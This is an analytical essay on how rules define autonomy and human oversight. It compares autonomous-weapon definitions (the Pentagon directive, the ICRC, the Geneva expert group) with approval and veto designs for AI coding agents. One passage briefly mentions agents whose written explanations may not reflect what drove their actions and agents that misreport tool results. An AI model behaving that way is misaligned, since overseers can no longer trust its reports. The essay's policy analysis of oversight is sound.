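# Where Autonomy Begins in Definitions of Human Oversight for AI Agents

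## The control loop and two examples used throughout

Human oversight of an automated system consists of the arrangements that let a person watch what the system does and approve, correct or limit it. Governments ask for it in weapons that find their own targets and, more recently, in AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or a payment account. Rules in both fields have to distinguish machines that a person controls from machines that act by themselves. In practice, this means deciding when a machine's action still counts as a person's decision.

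A fair amount of law depends on the answer. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions about people "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that many lawyers read those words as requiring a person inside the decision process. But it isn't always obvious which step is the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, which concerned a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though a bank granted or refused the loan. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead concerns what the overseer (the person whose approval, monitoring or limits are meant to control the system) must be able to do with a high-risk system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that the required abilities include monitoring the system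 for anomalies, interpreting its outputs and overriding them.

A 2024 White House framework, quoted in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), barred agencies from using AI intended to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. By contrast, an article in War Room (2026), published by the US Army War College, describes a model of combat in which the person no longer decides whether to act, but sets in advance the conditions under which the machine will. If those conditions are met a day later, while the person is asleep, it is unclear whether the person made the decision.

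### Sensing, deciding, acting

The loop in these phrases comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Each action affects the next measurement, which makes the process a loop. A person can take over any part of the loop. A 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, cited by DiNapoli, divided control systems roughly into closed loops without a human and systems that included a human.

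Military writers often mean a more specific loop. The US Air Force pilot John Boyd, trying to explain who won dogfights in the Korean War, split a pilot's decision-making into observing, orienting (making sense of the observations), deciding and acting. Marra and McNeil (2012), in *Understanding "The Loop"*, apply this scheme to an imaginary police drone above a highway. The drone's camera records the cars, its software identifies which one is speeding, a person or a machine decides whether to follow it, and the drone follows. A real mission repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times, and many of the cycles lead only to a small change of course.

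The finer vocabulary came from research on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. In this field, called supervisory control, a machine can run by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it remotely and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. For example, an operator might store a routine for removing a nut from a bolt. The arm grips, turns and pulls, and if the pull meets too much resistance, it turns again. One button starts the routine and another stops everything. The operator sets the rule for repeating a turn in advance and does not decide on each turn as it happens.

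### Ten levels and four functions

Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced a ten-level scale of automation that people still use. The version below follows Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
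| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

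Much of the argument about oversight concerns the middle of this table. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. Baum and Laux think this changes the kind of role the person has, and that the numbering hides the change by presenting it as one more step. From level 7 to level 9, the computer's power to act stays the same and only the person's knowledge decreases.

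A single number also poorly describes a system that does several things. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. These match Boyd's four steps fairly well. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, similarly defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. This definition applies to functions, so calling a whole machine "automated" is shorthand.

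A system can therefore be near the top of the scale in one function and near the bottom in another. Marra and McNeil's drone might observe and orient almost entirely by itself but need a person to decide and act. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs its driver to confirm every lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for any driver to intervene. A useful description of that car's autonomy has to name the function.

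Involving a person in more of the functions also does not reliably improve results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which people did a dynamic control task with different parts automated. Performance was worse when people and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone. When the system chose among the options, people had less work and understood the situation better, but performance improved only slightly. One laboratory task provides little evidence about weapons, but it casts doubt on the assumption that adding a person to a step always adds control.

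### How the loop terms reached weapons and then software

Militaries wanted to move people away from individual decisions mostly to gain speed. *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, predicted that drones able to perceive and act with little human input "will greatly shorten decision time". Critics adopted the same vocabulary. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning against what it called killer robots, sorted weapons into human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop, roughly according to whether a person must order the attack, can override it, or has no part in it.

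Officials have used the phrases ever since, and the statements DiNapoli collected show how far their position drifted. In 2020 the general commanding North American air defence told senators that the military had to move from the human in the loop to the human on the loop to make decisions "at the speed of relevance". In 2021 a colonel working on defences against small drones said that his side had no authority to take the human out of the loop. By 2024 the Defense Department's chief AI officer, asked whether a human would always be in the loop for every autonomous decision, didn't think that was possible any more.

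Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three lineages of the phrase "human in the loop" as it is used in writing on AI agents. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who watches an automated system and prevents unintended harm. In the weapons debate, it is someone who authorises a consequential action. Machine-learning researchers used the phrase for a person whose labels and corrections help to train a model. The user of an AI agent now has all three roles, since clicking "approve" may at once catch an error, grant authority and supply training data.

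Research on automation uses "out of the loop" in a different sense. It describes an operator who has lost track of what the system is doing, usually because the system has needed so little help. Such an operator can still be sitting at the console with a working approve button, and would then count as in the loop in the weapons sense.

### What an AI agent does

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks a coding agent to find out why discount codes fail at checkout and fix the problem. The agent's language model only produces text, so an ordinary program connects it to tools. The model writes a request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a search for "discount" in the repository, which holds the shop's code and its history. The program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes a request to open one of the files the search found.

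Each of these requests is a tool call, the smallest action a person could be asked to approve. A few calls later, the model identifies a possible cause: the code compares expiry dates from two different time zones. It edits a line and runs the tests. Two fail, so it edits another line and runs them again. Then it saves the change to the repository and calls the deployment tool, which releases the new version to customers.

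All four functions are present here, but some are easier to observe than others. Opening a file (acquiring information) and deploying (carrying out an action) are both recorded as tool calls. The analysis and the choice take place inside the model, so an overseer sees them only through the plans and explanations the model writes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect what drove the agent's actions. Agents also call real tools with the wrong arguments or misreport what a tool returned. Some designs divide the job among several model-driven roles, such as a planner, an executor and an evaluator, and information can get lost between them before any person sees a result.

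The surrounding program receives the model's request before the tool runs, so its developer can make it pause there. The program can show the deployment call to the shop owner and run it only after the owner clicks to approve, or it can run the call without asking.

### A munition and a coding agent

Two cases, one from each field, make the definitions easier to compare. The first is a loitering munition, an aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then flies into it. An operator sends it for 40 minutes into a box 20 km on a side to attack air-defence radars. Its sensors compare what they detect with a target profile, a stored description, in this case of the signal that a certain type of radar gives off. The operator has reason to think there are such radars in the box, but does not know where they are, which of them will switch on first, or who will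 be near that radar at the time.

In that description, the munition performs the first two functions, acquiring and analysing information, by itself. The description leaves the other two open, because the same airframe could fly with a radio link over which the operator must confirm each attack, a link over which the operator can only cancel an attack, or no link after launch.

The second example is the coding agent again, now with more jobs. It has a command line, a repository and permission to deploy, and it makes 300 tool calls in an hour. A user who spent half a minute on each call would need two and a half hours to approve that hour's work. Most of the calls read files or run tests. A few could delete customer records or release a broken version to the public, and these don't look very different from the rest, since listing a folder's contents and erasing the folder each take one short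 line of text.

It is hard to say which of the two is more autonomous. Marra and McNeil report that engineers judge autonomy by how rarely a machine needs its operator, how well it copes with surroundings nobody planned for, and how freely it can change its own plan. The munition without a link needs no operator for 40 minutes but can do only one kind of thing. The agent may ask its user a question every few minutes and still, between questions, choose a way of fixing the checkout that the user would never have thought of. The two also differ in whether their errors can be undone. Nobody can call back a warhead after impact, but a developer can often restore yesterday's version of a website, although records deleted without a backup may be lost.

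We can't classify the two cases with the loop terms either, at least until someone says which loop they refer to. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who would like the Defense Department to drop the terms, illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, including the choice to switch the system on, but is a monitor, on the loop, if it covers only keeping speed and distance. People disagree about military cases in the same way. When a pilot gives an uncrewed escort aircraft an order and the aircraft works out the rest, one could describe the pilot as on the loop, but DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

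The operator is in the loop if the loop covers the munition's whole flight, since there is no strike without a launch. But if the loop covers only the final dive, the version without a link has no human in it. The agent's hour of work can be divided in the same way. The shop owner asked for a working checkout, and the agent would have deployed nothing without that request. Whether the deployment was therefore the owner's decision depends on whether the rule applies to the whole task or to the single tool call, and a requirement for "a human in the loop" does not specify which.

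## Autonomy as selecting and engaging a target

Most weapons rules define autonomy by naming functions, which avoids the question of which loop a person is in. A weapon counts as autonomous if it performs certain functions without a person, whatever else it does automatically. Modern weapons navigate, manage their own sensors and diagnose their own faults, and few people object. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the laws of war, introduced the term "critical functions" for the automated functions that do raise legal and ethical concerns. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that most definitions name the same two functions, selecting a target and engaging it.

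Governments broadly agree that engaging a target means attacking it. Selecting a target is harder to define because an attack involves a long series of choices, some of which people make before the weapon is launched.

### Who selects the target under Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's definitions of autonomy in weapons are used well beyond the department. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, defines three categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let operators intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, either individually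 or as a specific group, such as a particular tank formation.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to impact. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing radio contact and prioritise targets using computer vision.

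Supervision does not make a weapon semi-autonomous. If the radar-hunting munition finds and chooses the radar while its operator watches for all 40 minutes with a finger on a cancel button, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Without the radio link, it is an autonomous weapon with no supervision. It is semi-autonomous only if the operator must confirm each attack. The classification therefore depends on who selects the target, not on the amount of automation or the presence of a person.

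The operator of the unlinked munition chose a type of air-defence radar and the area in which to attack it. Under the directive's glossary, that doesn't count as selecting a target, because a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, isn't specific enough.

The category determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. Some operator-supervised weapons are also exempt, such as those that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select objects rather than people. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 against incoming missiles and aircraft, seems to fit that exemption. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

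The directive bans none of the three categories, but it requires all of them to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

These rules date from January 2023, and the White House has ordered an update. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported in June 2026 that President Trump was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. Just Security's article, written during those 90 days, recommended keeping the directive's structure and making its definitions more precise.

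### The steps of an attack

Militaries describe an attack as a targeting cycle, a sequence of steps from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. When a target appears too late for normal planning, the usual steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. NATO adds "exploit" before "assess". The table below applies these steps to the munition without a radio link.

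| Step | What happens | What the munition does | Usual term in the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Someone or something detects a possible target | Picks up a radar signal | Identify, in a loose sense |
| Fix | They establish what it is and where | Matches the signal with its target profile and locates the source | Identify |
| Track | They keep following it | Keeps the signal in view | Usually none |
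| Target | They decide whether to attack it, and how | Commits to this radar and not another | Select |
| Engage | They attack | Dives and explodes | Engage |
| Assess | They check the result | Nothing | None |

The last column is approximate. In 2015, for example, the ICRC defined "select" to include searching for, identifying and tracking a target, which is nearly everything before the attack.

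Planned operations take much longer, and Sari goes through NATO's procedure to find where selection happens. NATO's governing council approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Staff then locate and describe candidates, and others check how good the intelligence is. In a validation review, people check whether each candidate is a lawful target, and it then goes on a list of targets, a restricted list or a list of things nobody may strike. Commanders rank the approved targets. Finally, the unit that carries out the attack must make sure that what it is about to strike is the target on the list. At each stage, people apply some criterion that reduces the number of candidates.

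People have usually done most of the selecting by the time a weapon "selects" a target. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that a definition should focus on how operator and machine divide the work. This seems right as a description, but the machine still determines which particular object the weapon will hit, and therefore which people will be near it. For example, the operator of a radar-seeking munition chooses a type of radar, but the munition selects the particular radar to hit, which may have a repair crew beside it.

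The difference has legal consequences. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives. The ICRC suggests that the operator must verify this before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that the operator can't, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, which nobody has identified at launch. The munition's operator can verify in advance that radars of this type are military equipment, but not that the signal the munition picks up in the 35th minute comes from one. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive raises the same problem, since it presupposes a verified target. If Sari is right, either the machine performs part of a legal duty, which the ICRC thinks no machine may do, or a person has to stay involved after launch.

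Some weapons act without a person but do not select targets. A cruise missile that flies to fixed coordinates hits whatever is there. A landmine may explode years after it was laid, when someone steps on it, but it does not compare possible targets, and its only criterion is the pressure of a foot. A definition based only on the absence of a human would have to include mines, but governments discussing autonomous weapons generally leave them to an older treaty, and Directive 3000.09 also excludes them.

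### The Red Cross definition and the Geneva text

The ICRC's current definition, which Sari quotes, covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. This is close to the American wording, but the ICRC also describes how the weapon selects a target. In the text it proposed to governments in 2025, the machine scans its surroundings and matches a person or object against a "pre-determined target profile". On this account, the user supplies a description and the weapon attacks something that fits it.

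If a weapon's target profile contains a radar's signal, the weapon can attack any source of that signal, including one the operator would have spared. Even people who check the profile carefully in advance may not know what it will match.

Governments have negotiated over their own definition in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari's EJIL: Talk! article *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls the formula a mixed success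 because it describes these weapons in detail but leaves important questions open.

Wording from an earlier draft still circulates. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The final text dropped "functionally integrated" and replaced "can" with "is capable of".

The reference to loss of life is what remains of a long argument over the word "lethal". Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, among others, wanted to keep the word because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and many others replied that the laws of war don't sort weapons by whether they kill, and that death is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of it. The munition's target is a machine, but air-defence radars tend to have crews,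 so it would be hard to argue that the reference to loss of life puts the munition outside paragraph 25.

The text is not binding. The expert group recommended that the treaty's Review Conference, in November 2026, endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Governments hoped for very different outcomes from that conference, according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and wanted states to decide for themselves how humans should control these weapons.

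### The dispute over "identify"

The American definition uses two verbs, "select" and "engage". The Geneva text adds a third, "identify", which delegates spent much of 2025 arguing about.

In 2019 the UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons agreed that autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. With "or", a weapon might qualify by performing only one of these functions autonomously, whereas "and" requires all of them, so fewer weapons qualify. According to Sari, delegations that preferred "and" in 2025 cited the 2019 conclusion in support, even though it used "or". The word "identify" had been in and out of the drafts for years. A draft of August 2024 had "identify, select and engage", and one from that November had "identify and/or select, and engage". In May 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands,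 removed "identify", reasoning that a weapon has to identify a target in order to select it.

Several governments wanted "identify" restored. They held that identifying and selecting are separate phases of an attack, and worried that the shorter text would blur the boundary with weapons the group didn't intend to cover. Delegates then turned out to mean different things by "identify". Varella recounts that some used it for recognising a person or object that matches a target profile, while others seemed to mean developing the profile.

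People build the munition's target profile, and the munition only matches signals against it. If identifying means building the profile, and an autonomous weapon has to identify as well as select and engage, then the munition isn't autonomous even when it flies without a link and attacks a radar that no person has seen. The ICRC warned that on this reading autonomous weapons would have to "pre-set their own target profile", which many existing ones cannot do. Sari doesn't think any weapon now in use could carry out the whole process of target selection on board, since even headquarters with far more computing power and data haven't fully automated it. A definition that required this would therefore cover few, if any, existing weapons.

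Sari counts at least five meanings of "identify" in the group's discussions: building a profile, matching an object to one, merely detecting an object, confirming that it is the particular target already chosen, and judging that it is a lawful military objective. The legal meaning could narrow the definition in the same way as profile-building, because a weapon that matches signals makes no legal judgement about them. A number of delegations nevertheless welcomed the word's return in 2026 because it seemed to strengthen the link with the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians.

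On the last day of the September 2025 session, the ICRC proposed keeping "identify" and defining it as scanning and matching. The December draft restored the verb without that definition, but added a sub-paragraph under which a weapon can still qualify when humans have set the parameters of its targets. Some governments then objected because they feared the clause would cover homing missiles that armed forces already use lawfully. A later draft therefore excluded a system when the people responsible for an attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

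Shortly before the group adopted the text, in den Bosch explained how to interpret that exclusion. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he said that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If the system determines which objects to attack within a class of targets, the exclusion doesn't apply and the system still meets the definition. The operator's choice of a type of radar is therefore not enough to exclude the munition under either the group's text or the US definition.

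France thought defining the verb was a mistake and preferred a broad characterisation. Other delegations supported this by pointing out that meeting the definition does not make a weapon prohibited, since the prohibitions are in a separate part of the text. This is a good argument for not worrying too much about marginal cases, but it is probably less persuasive to a government that expects the definition to become the scope of a future ban.

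### What a weapon can do and what its operators let it do

The American definitions classify a weapon as autonomous based on what it is able to do (it "can" select and engage targets), but as semi-autonomous based on what people plan to do with it (it "is intended to" engage only targets an operator has selected). A weapon that could select its own targets, but that its owners intend to use only against targets they have chosen, therefore appears to satisfy both definitions.

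The U.S. Department of Defense deals with part of this problem by requiring senior review for any weapon that has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. But a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if it has no mode in which it is *intended* to work autonomously, so the need for review still depends on intention. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker (the sensor in the missile's nose) switches on. The department's directive classes such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view at that moment. The seeker can't tell a chosen tank from another of the same model, so the classification depends on how the crew fires the missile.

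In Geneva, in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them in the definition. The group also understood that a system's capability determines whether it meets the definition, rather than its primary function or intended purpose. It had considered but not adopted proposals based on function and purpose.

**Harpy**, an Israeli loitering munition, closely resembles the example used so far. Its operators launch it into a predefined area, where it searches for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human approval. Just Security traces this ability to the early 1990s and considers Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Operators also use Harpy this way in practice, so it is autonomous by either capability or use.

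An anti-radiation missile also homes on radar signals. When a pilot fires one at a particular radar that planners have already approved, the missile uses the signal to hit more accurately but does not select the target. Sari notes that the missile starts to resemble an autonomous weapon if the crew widens the search so that the seeker may select any radar of that class in the area. A crew could use much the same hardware in both cases.

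A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that Libyan government forces had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel said the systems needed no data connection between the operator and the munition, and described this as a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and states that a human operator fully performs the drone's precision strikes.

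The panel's phrase describes what the drone could do, whereas STM's statement describes how operators are supposed to use it, so both could be true. If capability decides the classification, one can classify Kargu-2 by examining the drone and its software, without establishing what happened in Libya. A classification based on use would depend on the particular strike, in this case on whether an operator chose the convoy before the drone attacked it. Sari adds that even if the panel was right, its account doesn't establish that the drone developed and validated targets on board. It may only have matched sensor data to a stored description, but that would still meet either the American or the Geneva definition.

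**Altius.** The American company Anduril makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which work with its Lattice software. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who can step in while the drone carries out the whole mission. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator decides whether to attack. Just Security describes the Altius as a potentially autonomous weapon that its operators run as a semi-autonomous one.

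Under a strict capability test, the operator's final call makes no difference if the drone could attack without it. That depends on how hard the confirmation step is to remove. If the operator can switch it off in a menu, the drone is, for practical purposes, capable of attacking alone. If removing it would take new software and months of testing, it is harder to call the drone capable. A software update that the manufacturer has written but not released falls between these cases. Neither "can" nor "is capable of" specifies how much modification is allowed. The American directive instead requires a new review when a modification makes an existing weapon autonomous, or when the algorithms or intended targets of an approved autonomous weapon change substantially.

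The Geneva text is also less purely about capability than the chair's statement suggests, because its exception for specific groups of targets seems to depend on what people decide before a particular attack. A drone that can pick any tank in a valley may meet the definition when its operators send it after tanks in general but not when they send it after one formation they have identified, even though its capability is the same in both cases.

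Neither test is clearly better. Operators can abandon a restraint during a war, perhaps because jamming has cut the radio link and they would otherwise lose the drone. This favours a definition that covers the drone from the start. But a capability test without some exception would also cover many ordinary homing missiles, and it would give an army that always requires confirmation the same label as one that never does. A rule about how to design and test weapons probably needs the capability test, while a rule about who is responsible for a particular strike needs to be based on what the operators did.

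### Targets chosen upstream of the weapon

All of these definitions begin with a weapon, so they barely cover software that proposes a target before anyone has assigned a weapon to that target.

Israel's Habsora, one of the better-known decision-support systems, reportedly combines telephone, imagery and location data to suggest targets to intelligence analysts, for instance by checking that a suspicious telephone number is at a certain address. The Pentagon's Project Maven detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Sari separates such systems from autonomous weapons because they produce information and have no physical effects of their own. A human makes at least one decision between the output and an attack. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, likewise observed that an earlier Geneva draft would not cover AI-enabled decision support.

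The 2026 war in Iran made the issue more urgent. Just Security cites it as evidence that AI already automates or advises on steps in an attack before and after a crew aims and fires a weapon. The Pentagon's categories, which apply to weapon systems, don't capture this well. Suppose software compares thousands of buildings, ranks them and recommends one, an officer agrees, and a guided bomb flies to the coordinates. The officer has formally selected the target, so the bomb is at most semi-autonomous. The classification doesn't reflect the software's role, even though the software did most of the comparing and narrowing that Sari calls target selection.

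One reason to leave such software out is that, as Sari points out, some of these tools inform decisions that remain open. A rule that treated all of them as part of an autonomous weapon would fail to distinguish advising from attacking. But Sari acknowledges that other tools reduce the operator's role to confirmation. In those cases, the software, officer and bomb together may do much the same as an autonomous weapon, and only the officer's agreement legally distinguishes them from one.

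The final Geneva wording might cover slightly more of the systems that feed a weapon than its drafters meant. Under the older phrase, "functionally integrated", a component belonged to the weapon system only if it had a meaningful link to the weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s example is a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station wasn't part of the weapon. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and the closest launcher attacks, the components involved may change from strike to strike, and it may be impossible to list them in advance. Read literally, the text could make some sensors and analytical programs part of a weapon, and therefore subject to the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. The chair told delegates that the new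 phrase meant the same as the old one. In any case, the officer's recommendation software would not become part of the weapon, because the officer's decision is a human intervention between selection and attack.

General AI models are even harder to classify. The same language model can summarise reports in one office and rank targets in another, and its developer may not know which it is doing. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publicly disputed several issues, including the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The phrase "fully autonomous" is common in public debate, but the glossary of Directive 3000.09 does not define it. It could mean every weapon in the directive's autonomous category, or only those that no operator supervises. Under either reading, a restriction on fully autonomous weapons would not obviously cover a model that recommends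 targets to an officer, because under the directive a weapon that carries out the officer's decision is not autonomous.

According to an article in Just Security, it is unclear where "agentic warfare" would fall in the Pentagon's categories. The company Scale AI uses this term for warfare in which AI agents would plan and carry out actions over several steps and propose courses of action to commanders.

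The coding agent from the online shop is outside all of these definitions because it isn't a weapon. It would remain outside Directive 3000.09 even if an army used it to break into enemy computers, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". One can still apply the test by asking who selected what the agent acted on. If the user names a file and a line and dictates the change, the user has selected the target and the agent only carries out the edit. If the user instead asks for a working checkout, the agent finds the files, picks one and changes it, which is close to what the munition does with radars in its box.

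The comparison works best for actions that resemble a strike, such as deleting a customer's records, where we can ask whether the user or the agent chose those records. It works less well for the hour as a whole. The munition makes one choice from a class that someone described beforehand, whereas many of the agent's tool calls only determine what it will look at next. The agent also had nothing like a target profile. The user described the result they wanted, and the agent had to work out what kind of thing to change.

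## In the loop and on the loop as required approval and possible veto

Another common way to draw the line is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. This question doesn't involve a target, so it suits a coding agent as well as a munition. Baum and Laux base their definitions on it. They write H for a human and P for a decision process, meaning anything that produces an output such as a score, a recommendation or an action.

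H is in the loop with respect to P if and only if "no causal chain manifestation of P can effectively generate a decision output" unless H contributes. A causal chain manifestation is one way the process P can run, so P can never produce an output without H. H is on the loop if and only if "all default causal chain manifestations of P effectively generate a decision output", but H could intervene to prevent, modify or override either that output or P itself. A default run is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes.

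Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. A person in the loop is necessary for every output, while a person on the loop is necessary only for the outputs they change. Those outputs depend on that person as much as they would have depended on someone's approval.

### Approval and a timed veto

At level 5 of the ten-level scale of automation, the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. To see why Baum and Laux treat this as a difference in kind, suppose the online shop's coding agent has repaired the checkout and asks to deploy the new version. The program around the agent shows the request to the shop owner and waits 30 seconds for a response.

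| What the owner does | If silence means no | If silence means yes |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "approve" | The agent deploys | The agent deploys |
| Clicks "reject" | The agent does not deploy | The agent does not deploy |
| Doesn't answer | The agent does not deploy | The agent deploys |
| Owner's position | In the loop | On the loop |

The two designs could have the same buttons and the same countdown, and differ only in what the agent does when the owner doesn't respond. The owner is on the loop if the agent deploys anyway, and in the loop if it doesn't. Changing the length of the countdown doesn't turn one design into the other, so an owner can have 30 days to object and still be on the loop, or one second to approve and still be in the loop, although with one second the agent will rarely get to deploy anything.

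The default's effect in a particular company, however, depends on how often people there fail to answer. If the agent makes 20 requests in a week and the owner answers all of them in time, both designs produce the same deployments. If the owner misses four, the design that requires approval blocks those four, and the design that only allows a veto releases them.

Both defaults exist in current products. The coding agent Devin shows its user a plan before it starts work. By default, it waits thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeds, according to *Interactive Planning*, a help page from its maker, Cognition. A user can reverse the default by clicking "Wait for my approval". *Deployments and environments*, a guide from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes two separate rules for releasing software. A company can require a reviewer to approve each deployment, or it can set a timer that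 delays the deployment by between one minute and 30 days. The timer puts someone on the loop only if that person can cancel the job while it waits. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling agents in businesses in which the system terminates an action or keeps holding it if the approval request times out.

The definition of "in the loop" is stricter than most people's use of the phrase, because it rules out any run without the person. GitHub lets a company list up to six users or teams as reviewers but needs only one of them to approve. No single reviewer is necessary, so H has to be the whole group. By default, administrators can also force a deployment through without the reviewers, so a company that wants its reviewers to be in the loop in the strict sense has to switch that option off. *Faramesh* (2026), another design for checking agents' actions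 before they run, raises the same problem, because either a policy change or a human approval can settle what happens to a suspended action. Human approval is also not sufficient there, since the software then evaluates the action again and may still refuse it.

Other writers use "in the loop" for both positions. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, developers should keep "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". The ability to deny is a veto, so an agent that acts unless its user objects could comply, even though that user is only on the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, law professors whom DiNapoli cites, define a human in the loop as someone involved in a particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. They acknowledge that this includes some people whom others would describe as on the loop.

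### Veto before the effect and review after it

Baum and Laux call a position on the loop synchronous if the person can intervene before an output takes effect. They call it asynchronous if the person reviews what the system has already done and can only change how it behaves in future.

The time between an agent's decision and a person's review doesn't reliably show whether the review came before or after the action took effect. Suppose the shop owner reads a list of the day's deployments at 6 pm. If the agent has queued them all for release at 7 pm, the owner can remove one before any customer sees it, perhaps eight hours after the agent decided on it. Baum and Laux call this queue "synchronous with latency". If the agent instead released each version when it was ready, the owner can't prevent any of the releases on the list. Even a very quick review can come after the effect, as when a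 developer sees a command to delete records one second after it ran.

We therefore have to say which effect we mean. An edit to the shop's code changes the repository at once but doesn't reach customers until the agent deploys it, so a person who reads the edits before then can still protect the customers. Restoring yesterday's version of a website limits the damage from a bad release, but some customers will already have run into the broken checkout. For the loitering munition, the relevant effect is the explosion, so an operator with a cancel link has a veto until the munition can no longer break off its dive.

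Baum and Laux's definition of "on the loop" includes interventions that change "P itself", so it covers someone who reads last week's log and adjusts the agent's settings, as well as someone who sets limits beforehand and can revise them. Neither could have stopped any of the logged actions. Many people who hear that a human is on the loop probably imagine someone who could, so the phrase is misleading unless the writer also states when the person can intervene.

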